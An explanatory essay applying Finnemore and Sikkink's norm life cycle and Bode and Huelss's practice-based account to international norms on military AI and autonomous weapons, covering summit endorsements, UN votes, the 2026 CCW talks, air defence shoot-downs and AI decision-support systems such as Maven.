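# How International Norms on AI Emerge and Spread: Constructivist Accounts and Their Evidence

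## What a norm is, and the three stages of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle

An international norm is a standard of conduct that states share and expect of one another, whether or not a treaty records it. Since the mid-2010s, governments, militaries and campaigners have argued over which norms should apply to artificial intelligence in war, especially to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Most of what states have accepted so far, in summit declarations and UN resolutions, is not legally binding. Compliance would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but whether a drone waited for its operator's approval before firing depends on software and settings that outsiders rarely see. Why would a state follow a rule that courts won't enforce and inspectors can rarely check?

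Realists, who explain state conduct by power and security, answer that it would not, unless the rule happens to suit it. Liberal institutionalists, who work from rational-choice theory, are more hopeful. They see states as self-interested bargainers that set up rules to achieve gains none could achieve alone. But such a bargain loses much of its appeal when no party can tell whether the others are keeping it. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, group the two schools together because both assume calculating egoists who "never honor contracts out of a sense of obligation".

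Constructivism is the school of international relations that explains state conduct partly by shared ideas, identities and norms. Constructivists accept that states pursue interests, but argue that what a government wants depends partly on what kind of state it believes it is. A government that thinks of its armed forces as law-abiding may forgo a weapon that law-abiding forces do not use, even without inspections.

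March and Olsen call the two ways of reasoning the logic of consequences and the logic of appropriateness. Under the first, an actor estimates what each option would bring and picks the one that best serves its goals. Under the second, it works out what situation it is in and what someone in its position is supposed to do. For example, if a defence ministry were deciding whether to buy a drone that selects its own targets, officials reasoning from consequences would weigh the military advantage against the cost, the reactions of rivals and the odds of exposure. Officials reasoning from appropriateness would ask whether a responsible military uses such drones. They might therefore take account of a rule that nobody can check, even though it would carry little weight in a calculation of consequences.

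Real decisions mix the two logics, and March and Olsen describe several ways they might combine. The clearer logic may dominate, so rules may matter more where officials cannot foresee an agreement's effects or measure their rivals' capabilities. Military AI plausibly fits that description. The mixture may also change over time. States enter an arrangement for instrumental reasons, experience within it builds identities and routines, and the next generation of officials inherits the routines without recalculating their consequences. In either case, an observer cannot infer a state's motive from its restraint.

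### Norms, laws and the weapons in question

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition that most of the field accepts. The word "appropriate" matters because those who share a norm think it ought to be followed and disapprove when someone breaks it. Others may think the norm itself is wrong, as with the norms that supported slavery, which slaveholders and many others thought proper. Support for a norm can vary in strength, and a norm may hold in one region but not in another.

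Because states sometimes break norms, Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how states justify their actions. A government that recognises no obligation has no reason to explain itself, so a rule-breaker's excuses are evidence that the rule exists. Their example is the US government's explanations for keeping land mines in South Korea. They deliberately keep this test separate from behaviour, because otherwise the claim that norms change what states do would be true by definition.

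Social norms are informal, and John Thøgersen's *Social Norms* contrasts them with codified norms such as legal rules. Some legal scholars have promoted them as an efficient alternative to law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. Between states, a legal norm usually takes the form of a treaty that binds the parties that ratify it. The same standard can be both a social norm and a legal one, and it can be a social norm for decades before states write it into a treaty.

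An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats usually add "lethal" and write LAWS. They have argued over the definition mainly within the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and decides by consensus, so one objector can block a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016 to build on earlier expert meetings. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

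The wording continued to change in 2026. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called the description then under discussion "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. At the final session, Israel's delegate welcomed the added words "with lethal force", according to a United Nations transcript. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, according to a later transcript. In November the CCW's parties agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

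Human control is the requirement that people exercise real judgement over the use of force. Its advocates often call it "meaningful human control", while the experts' draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To keep humans in control, the draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human involvement, and either be able to deactivate it in time or give it a way to disable itself. States can still dispute how much control a given context requires.

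### The life cycle

Constructivists of the 1990s could explain why shared standards constrain states better than they could explain how standards come to be shared. Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed the existing research, drawing their examples mostly from women's rights and the laws of war, and found a recurring pattern of three stages. They argue that different people drive each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

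| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialisation |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Conformity that people take for granted | Habit and training |

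Norm entrepreneurs are people or organisations who work to persuade states to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, began campaigning for medical staff and the wounded to be treated as neutrals because of his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organisation that became the ICRC, and the first Geneva Convention followed. Commanders at the time regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to replace an existing idea of what was proper.

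Much of this work lies in choosing words. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed the practice "female genital mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build one for the purpose, while others use an existing body such as the UN or the World Bank, whose other work then influences the norms it promotes. Finnemore and Sikkink think it very difficult to explain why most entrepreneurs act without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. Networks of campaigners can rarely coerce a powerful state, so they have to persuade it.

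Once enough states have adopted the norm, a cascade begins, in which the remaining states adopt it faster and for different reasons. Governments and campaigners press the holdouts with praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or material incentives. Finnemore and Sikkink call this process socialisation. Holdouts give way partly because they want legitimacy, both abroad and at home, where citizens judge their government in part by what other countries think of it. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. After the first Geneva Convention, the ICRC did much of this work by helping states teach soldiers the new rules and by collecting and publishing information on violations. Such publicity depends on facts, and when the violation is a software setting, the audience expected to disapprove may never hear of it.

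At the end of a cascade, a norm is internalised and people stop arguing about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether medics deserve immunity in war. Professions and bureaucracies sustain an internalised norm through training, which teaches soldiers, doctors and lawyers what to value, and through repetition, which turns compliance into habit. Such a norm would come closest to making verification unnecessary, because officials would not seriously consider the forbidden option. It is also the hardest kind to detect, because researchers look for people justifying a norm, and people rarely justify one that nobody questions.

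### The tipping point, and the case of women's suffrage

The tipping point, at which a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, lies between emergence and cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink propose two hypotheses about it, both of which they call tentative. One is that tipping rarely happens before one-third of all states have adopted the norm, or about 65 of today's 193 UN members. One-third is only a minimum, and nothing in their account implies that a norm that reaches it will go on to spread.

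The other hypothesis is that a cascade requires some, but not all, of the critical states to adopt the norm. A state is critical if the norm's purpose would be compromised without its support, and which states are critical varies by issue. France and Britain, for example, were essential to the spread of the first Geneva Convention in Europe. A state may also be critical because of its moral standing. For autonomous weapons, the obvious candidates are the states that build and field them, and signatures from countries without such weapons, however many, would not meet the condition.

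Women's suffrage is Finnemore and Sikkink's most fully developed case. They date the start of the norm's emergence to the 1848 Seneca Falls Conference in the United States. An international campaign began only in 1904, with the founding of the International Women's Suffrage Association. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote. The United States and Britain, home to several of the original campaigners, followed ten to twenty years later. That order counts against the idea that norms spread because the strongest states impose them. By 1930, twenty states had adopted women's suffrage, about one-third of those then in existence. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years.

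The pace of adoption rose from about one every four years (twenty in eighty-two years) to more than two a year (forty-eight in twenty years). This comparison slightly overstates the support for the model, because the count starts decades before any country had acted. If the count starts in 1890, the pace still rises about fivefold.

The better evidence is a change in why countries adopted women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink rely on a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. After 1930, countries adopted it with no domestic pressure, and international influences mattered far more. This shift is what one would expect if socialisation had replaced persuasion, whereas faster adoption alone could have many explanations. The cascade also began without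 a treaty. The norm spread in much the same way in Latin America, which had had a regional women's commission since 1928, and in regions without such a body.

Women's suffrage is easier to study than norms on military AI because anyone can find out whether a country lets women vote. Countries adopted suffrage by passing a public law, whereas a researcher counting adopters of an AI norm has to decide whether signing a non-binding declaration is enough. For norms in treaty form, Finnemore and Sikkink suggest taking the treaty's entry into force as a sign of critical mass. The suffrage case supports the sequence of stages well, but it offers much less help with rules that can be broken in secret.

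### What the model leaves open

Many norms never reach a tipping point. Some people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful temperance movement, but it failed to reach critical mass. Finnemore and Sikkink report one explanation, developed by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, that campaigns are most effective across cultures when they concern legal equality of opportunity, or bodily harm to vulnerable people with a short causal chain between the act and the injury. Campaigners against autonomous weapons can point to bodily harm, but a short causal chain is harder to show, since the chain may run from a programmer through a commander to a machine. Other scholars in Finnemore and Sikkink's survey hold that clear and specific norms do better than ambiguous ones. By that standard, a definition still under revision in 2026 was a handicap. Finnemore and Sikkink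 concede, however, that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and no criteria for predicting where or when they will.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norm entrepreneurs calculate means and ends as carefully as anyone, with the aim of changing what other people want. They call this "strategic social construction" and reject the habit of treating norms and rationality as opposites. Proof that a campaigner, or a government that takes up the cause, is self-interested therefore does not refute the model. But because the model is compatible with almost any motive, it is difficult to test by looking at motives. A better test is to trace who adopted the norm, when, and under whose pressure.

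That sequence begins with someone arguing for change. A standard that grows out of how militaries already build and operate their weapons, without a campaigner or debate, has no obvious place in it. Finnemore and Sikkink come closest to describing this in their discussion of habit, where they allow that procedural changes can lead to "gradual and inadvertent" convergence on new norms.

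## Diplomatic evidence: have norms on military AI reached a tipping point?

### A campaign modelled on earlier bans

The emergence stage is easy to find in the record on autonomous weapons. Non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013, a year before the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject. The campaign's name frames the issue, much as renaming "female circumcision" as "female genital mutilation" did. By November 2017 the campaign counted 22 states that wanted a ban, none of them a leading developer of autonomous weapons.

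Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), argued that the campaign against autonomous weapons had borrowed methods that did not suit its target. Earlier campaigns, such as those against landmines and blinding lasers, each opposed a distinct object that governments could give up altogether. Autonomy is a function that a military can add to a drone, tank or missile without changing how it looks, so it is hard to say what a ban would cover. Campaigners also argued that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but that argument weakens if targeting software improves. Rosert and Sauer advised them to rely more on human dignity, because the objection to letting machines decide who dies holds however accurate the machines are. They also recommended calling for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a category of weapon.

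*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the rest. In 2025, most states in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) also endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment".

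### Counting the adopters

If a norm is cascading, states should be adopting it at an increasing rate. The simplest count of adopters comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Each summit has produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse. At the first, the United States launched a separate text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. The REAIM figures below come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

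| Text | Endorsing states | Share of 193 UN members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | About 26% | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 | About 26% | Yes | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | About 31% | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 | About 21% | No | No |

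The Seoul text came within a few states of Finnemore and Sikkink's minimum for a tipping point, about 65. Seventeen months later, in A Coruña, support for the next text was about a third lower. Lower turnout explains only part of the fall. Nearly 100 countries took part in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). In A Coruña, 85 attended and fewer than half of them endorsed the outcome.

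The fall in endorsements doesn't prove that twenty governments changed their minds, because each summit produced a new text, and a state that endorsed the Blueprint did not revoke its endorsement by declining to sign the Pathways. The number of states that have endorsed at least one of the texts can only rise, and it may already exceed 65. But in a cascade, holdouts come under growing pressure to join, and more than half of the governments present in A Coruña felt able to decline.

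Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest much wider support. Bruun and colleagues record that in December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 6 against and 7 abstaining. A second resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. By this measure, support is well past the one-third threshold. However, the resolutions committed the states that voted for them to very little. The one on military AI arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, while the one on autonomous weapons encouraged further talks and urged the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". The 167 votes and the 40 endorsements in A Coruña came two months apart, and the most likely reason for the difference in numbers is that the summit text came closer to prescribing what governments should do.

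The number of states that want a treaty is a better measure of commitment. It had reached 98 midway through the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is just over half of the UN's members and well above one-third.

Growth in support has sped up, but not dramatically. The campaign gained its first 22 states in about four and a half years, or roughly five a year. It went from 22 to 98 in another nine years, or a little over eight a year. By comparison, adoption of women's suffrage sped up about fivefold at its tipping point, even by the lower count. The campaign's figures also overstate the acceleration, because the 22 states wanted a ban, while the 98 wanted a binding instrument of some kind, which is easier to support.

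Whether the norm has passed one-third depends on what counts as adopting it. Nearly every state has adopted it if a UN vote is enough, but none has if adoption means being bound by a treaty in force, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest as the sign of critical mass for norms in treaty form. Many of the 98 states asking for a rule have no autonomous weapons to give up, so Finnemore and Sikkink's other condition, the support of critical states, is a better test.

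### The critical states

The United States did more than any other military power to promote norms of responsible use, but it has since stopped doing so. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before the A Coruña meeting, traces the change. Under President Biden, the US government took an active part in the first two summits and set up working groups to carry out its Political Declaration, a process that stopped after the change of administration in 2025. In October 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported the previous one, and warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI.

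The General Assembly's vote totals barely reflected this change. Breaking Defense reported that an earlier vote on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 5, with the United States in favour. In December 2025, 164 states again voted in favour, but the United States voted against. Because the totals count all states equally, they can stay the same even when a norm loses its most important supporter.

China has changed its position too, though less abruptly. It endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but not the Blueprint in 2024, mainly because of the wording on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. Yet two months after Seoul, President Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced the agreement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.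 China seems to have objected less to the principle than to accepting it in a text other countries had drafted.

China has said it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few. According to Breaking Defense, the Chinese definition includes only systems with no human oversight that nobody can shut off once released. Almost no military would want such a weapon, so China would give up little by renouncing it.

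Russia's opposition was the most consistent, and it was decisive at the CCW's review conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last days of the conference. The article appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The protocol then became a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly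 objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Less partisan reports support the main points. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a "softened agreement" without a commitment to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakening to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

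Russia spent a night getting the verb "negotiate" removed, presumably because it expected the word to create pressure later on. That fits the constructivist view that words can constrain states. But Russia resisted the prospect of pressure, whereas under the norm life cycle model holdouts should give way. The CCW's consensus rule made it easy for Russia to resist, so the outcome reflects the views of the most reluctant party more than those of the other 127. Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one in the General Assembly or outside the UN, as others did with landmines, but the states that build the most advanced systems might well stay out.

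### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 November, during the Geneva conference, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding about major military decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

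By either description, the understanding is broader than Xi's with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. It was also a change of tone for Trump, who had resisted curbs on AI when Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026).

If Bessent's account is right, two of the most critical states now accept roughly the same standard. Russia accepted something similar in 2019, when the CCW's experts agreed by consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. The critical-state condition is therefore close to being met, at least in words, for the principle that humans should stay involved, but not for binding limits. The principle is also vague enough that an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds might satisfy it, so it would hardly constrain the major military powers that accept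 it. Those powers reject the more demanding rule that campaigners want, even though it has majority support.

### How analysts read the record

Just Security uses Finnemore and Sikkink's vocabulary. It argues that, with the United States disengaged, no major military power is strongly involved in the REAIM process unless China steps up, so "achieving a global norm cascade" has become even harder. It still expects the summits to help participants clarify and internalise norms. In the life cycle, internalisation comes after the cascade, so Just Security is in effect suggesting that a group of willing militaries could skip a stage. That seems plausible for close allies that train together, but it would do little to restrain their rivals.

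RSIS is somewhat more hopeful about the summits, because middle powers founded them and can keep them going. It rejects the suggestion that fewer states signed in A Coruña because the discussion had moved to the UN, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. It adds that the Pathways left out three of the five core recommendations of an expert commission set up through REAIM, including a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. If states declined to sign because the text was too demanding, they did so even after its drafters had dropped the most demanding parts.

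The most systematic survey is Sweijs and Romansky's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024). They compared seven international initiatives on military AI, including the first REAIM text, the Political Declaration, NATO's AI strategy and the CCW experts' 2019 principles, alongside several on civilian AI. They sorted these documents' principles into seven areas, such as reliability and compliance with international law, and rated how much attention each document gave to each area based on word count and level of detail, a method they call "admittedly rough". They also assessed the norms on three conditions that help a norm spread: whether key states are willing to adopt it, whether others can verify compliance, and whether anyone can enforce it.

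Compliance with international law met the first condition but fell well short of the other two. Nearly every initiative affirmed it, but few specified which treaties or principles applied, and there were no agreed red lines. Responsibility was similarly weak as a norm. All but two of the initiatives mentioned it, but those on military AI generally avoided specifying where one party's responsibility ends and another's begins. In both cases, states agreed more readily to general statements than to specific commitments.

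Events since 2024 have mostly borne out Sweijs and Romansky's concerns. They warned that key states might refuse commitments for fear of losing an advantage, and the United States has since abandoned the Political Declaration process. They also recommended moving from concepts to technical and operational detail. The organisers of the A Coruña summit tried this by devoting its text to implementation, but fewer states endorsed it. The American withdrawal came at the same time, so the drop in support can't be attributed to the extra detail alone.

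Norms on civilian AI look further along the norm life cycle. Sweijs and Romansky's survey includes the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the EU's AI Act, so in Europe at least, binding law has followed declared principles. Bruun and colleagues report that in August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote on the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military uses. States may find it easier to agree when no rival can gain a battlefield advantage by breaking the rules. But a panel and a dialogue impose few duties, and the EU's law doesn't cover defence, so the civilian record offers little evidence that military norms will follow.

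### Is the model too linear?

Some constructivists think the image of a life cycle is misleading. Antje Wiener, whose books include *A Theory of Contestation* (2014), argues that people keep disputing what a norm means after formally accepting it, and that its meaning depends on how they use it. On this view, no finished standard passes from one state to the next.

The CCW's debates fit her account well. A tally of states that support human control would miss two disagreements. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states endorse "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that existing law already requires it, while the United States regards it as useful guidance. Delegates have also disagreed over whether a weapon must "identify" targets, as well as select and engage them, to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore said it must, partly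 to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were among those that thought the word would narrow the scope too much.

Alan Bloomfield argues in *Norm Antipreneurs and Theorising Resistance to Normative Change* (2016) that the model pays too little attention to opponents. He calls those who defend the existing order "norm antipreneurs" and argues that they often have the advantage because institutions already favour the status quo. Russia's conduct in Geneva closely fits this description, since the consensus rule meant it could withhold agreement without having to persuade anyone.

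Defenders of the life cycle can reasonably reply that Finnemore and Sikkink allowed for norms that fail, and that their model predicts a stalemate over binding rules when critical states refuse. But if stalling, reversal and endless dispute are all compatible with the model, it describes successful norms better than it explains why others fail. The American reversal is particularly hard to explain, because it followed a change of government at home, and the model barely covers critical states that adopt a norm and then drop it.

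### What endorsements leave out

Even a complete cascade of endorsements would not show that militaries had changed their behaviour. Sweijs and Romansky call it "norm signalling" when states profess a norm to improve their reputation or gain a seat in the discussions, without changing what they do. With military AI, outsiders would struggle to tell signalling from compliance, because the same system can run with or without AI and its owner can update the software after an inspection. A state can also follow a standard that it refuses to sign, as China may be doing with human control over nuclear weapons.

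ABC News reports that drones able to strike targets independently have not been widely deployed, though activists say militaries have used them in a few conflicts. Governments may be holding back because they think such weapons are wrong or would bring disgrace. They may just as well be waiting for the technology to become reliable, or deploying it without saying so. We can't tell which from the number of states that have endorsed a declaration.

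## Evidence from weapons in use: Bode and Huelss on norms formed through practice

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, who study international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, look for norms in how militaries design, test and operate weapons. They argue that these practices have been shaping a standard for human control for decades, mostly out of public view and since well before diplomats took up the subject.

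### From practice to principle

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss criticise models such as the norm life cycle, which they say look for new norms only in public deliberation and deal almost entirely with fundamental norms. These are general standards of what is morally or legally right, such as human rights. Bode and Huelss add procedural norms, which are standards of what is functionally suitable within an organisation. Their military examples include efficiency, obedience to orders and defeating the enemy.

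Bode and Huelss start with a practice, meaning a patterned way of acting in a social setting. Suppose a navy lets software pick out incoming missiles because sailors react too slowly. It works, so other ships adopt it, and rival navies copy it for fear of falling behind. It becomes a procedural norm by the time instructors teach it to new crews as the correct procedure. That procedural norm then changes how people understand a fundamental norm. States may agree that humans must control the use of force, but if nobody has specified how much control is enough, the amount that crews already exercise becomes the obvious benchmark. In March and Olsen's terms, officers first chose the practice by weighing its consequences, but now follow it because it is considered appropriate.

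Antje Wiener had already placed procedures at the bottom of her typology of norms, where they put fundamental norms into effect. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape fundamental norms. They suspect that procedures are powerful partly because they provoke little ethical argument. Parliaments are unlikely to debate a change to a targeting checklist, for example.

Their main precedent is the US drone programme. American strikes on suspected terrorists were legally contested throughout, but they became routine, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of them. The precedent is imperfect because the US government defended the strikes in public and other states objected. This norm, if it is one, therefore formed at least partly through open argument.

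In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss call the wider process "silent norm-making". Their 2024 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality*, refines this idea by distinguishing normality (what is usual) from normativity (what ought to be done). It proposes that what people usually do often shapes ideas about what ought to be done, whereas scholars tend to assume the reverse.

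One of its examples is the target profile, the pattern of sensor data, such as a heat shape or radar signature, that a weapon treats as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but includes more people and objects that nobody meant to attack. Choosing how to balance these errors is therefore a moral decision, even if the engineers who make it consider it technical. Another example is Skynet, a programme in which the US National Security Agency searched phone records for suspicious patterns of movement. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a member of al-Qaeda, apparently because his reporting trips looked abnormal. Skynet's output could inform the choice of targets, though the programme did not automate any decision to kill.

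### Air defence: 28 systems and five failures

The 2018 article proposed a research programme and offered little evidence that practice had already changed a norm. Bode has since led AutoNorms, a project that began in 2020 with funding from the European Research Council. It compares China, Japan, Russia and the United States, using open sources and interviews.

Air defence is a useful case because militaries automated it early. Low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to respond, and by about 1980 several navies had guns and missiles that could track and engage targets on their own. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems that protect a ship or base at short range, eleven defend a wider area and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each one they recorded what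 the software does, how upgrades changed it and, where they could, how fast the system responds and how many targets it can track at once.

Most such systems have a manual mode, in which the operator approves each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator supervises and can call off an attack. In automatic mode, several close-in systems, including the French Crotale and the Dutch Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine or ten. An operator with six seconds can do little more than trust the machine or stop it. Bode and Watts argue that human control has lost much of its meaning here because the operator has no real chance to deliberate.

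Someone still has to switch on the automatic mode. A captain who does so in open water, with missiles on the way, judges the use of force earlier, and for a whole situation instead of a single target. Bode and Watts accept that this kind of control matters, but they regard control at the moment of attack as decisive. Many militaries would disagree, and the catalogue can't show which view is right.

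Bode and Watts then examined five occasions on which air defence systems shot down the wrong aircraft.

| Aircraft | System | Deaths | What the operators faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Aegis, on the USS Vincennes | 290 | About four minutes to decide, during a gun battle with Iranian boats |
| British Tornado and US Navy F-18, March and April 2003 | Patriot | 3 in total | In the Tornado's case, an apparent Iraqi missile that gave no friendly signal |
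| Malaysia Airlines 17, July 2014 | Buk | 298 | A launcher that was probably working without its usual radar and command support |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, January 2020 | Tor-M1 | 176 | About ten seconds to interpret the radar, with no link to superiors, according to Iran |

The Vincennes is the best documented of these cases. Its crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although their displays showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and the old number now belonged to an American plane landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and pointed to stress among the crew. Bode and Watts reply that a design is part of the problem if it overwhelms a crew under stress. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar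 data and judged that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

The evidence on automation's role is weaker in the other two airliner cases. Nobody outside the units involved knows whether the Buk and the Tor were in manual or automatic mode. Iran said its crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, which suggests manual mode, since software is unlikely to have confused the two. Poor training and high alert might explain both disasters without automation having played much of a part.

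Bode and Watts chose these five cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often operators exercise control well. They do show that having a person at the console doesn't reliably ensure human judgement. On whether militaries find this acceptable, Bode and Watts point out that governments mostly blamed human error and that militaries kept adding automation to air defence afterwards.

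### Loitering munitions and decision support

A loitering munition is an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, then dives into it and explodes. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 of them and studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. In most cases the system designates the target and a person authorises each strike. But some manufacturers hint that their products could attack without approval, and the makers of the Turkish Kargu-2 have given conflicting accounts of its abilities. Bode and Watts were also concerned about the munitions' use against people and in towns, and about their effects over a wide area.

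Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, adds that the operator often launches a loitering munition without knowing exactly what it will strike. Models designed for use against people can stay in the air for fifteen minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A street that was empty at launch may be full of people by the time the munition finds a target.

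AI decision-support systems are used earlier in the process to sift through data, forecast how a battle might develop or suggest targets, and they leave the decision to a person. Bode draws on a 2024 review of these systems that she wrote with Anna Nadibaidze and Qiaochu Zhang. Journalists have written most about the US military's Project Maven and the software used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Bode concludes that these systems leave people less time to think and can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A target may pass through several systems before an officer sees it, so the officer may not know which parts of the case for striking it a person has checked.

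Maven, now supplied by the software company Palantir, has since had a much larger role. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Little can be inferred from this average about how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared their lists beforehand.

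One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It remains unproven that Maven had any part in choosing the school.

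Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Having a human make the final decision is reassuring only if that person's approval counts as enough control, however little time they had to check. Bode thinks practice has produced a standard very close to this.

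### An unchosen standard, and how diplomats treated it

Bode concludes from these three kinds of system that a reduced form of human control now counts as "appropriate". She writes, "The current shape of this norm is not intentional". It developed over decades as engineers and officers in many countries solved one practical problem after another. She wants governments to decide openly what the people in the loop are there to do, whether that is catching errors, slowing decisions down or taking responsibility.

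In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode examined how delegates at the CCW talks responded to the way militaries use existing weapons such as air defence systems. She found that delegates ignored these practices, distanced themselves from them or endorsed them. Bode and Huelss expect that militaries will have no reason to change a practice that delegates ignore, and may rely more on one that delegates endorse. They see public criticism as most likely to bring about change, although much depends on whether binding rules follow.

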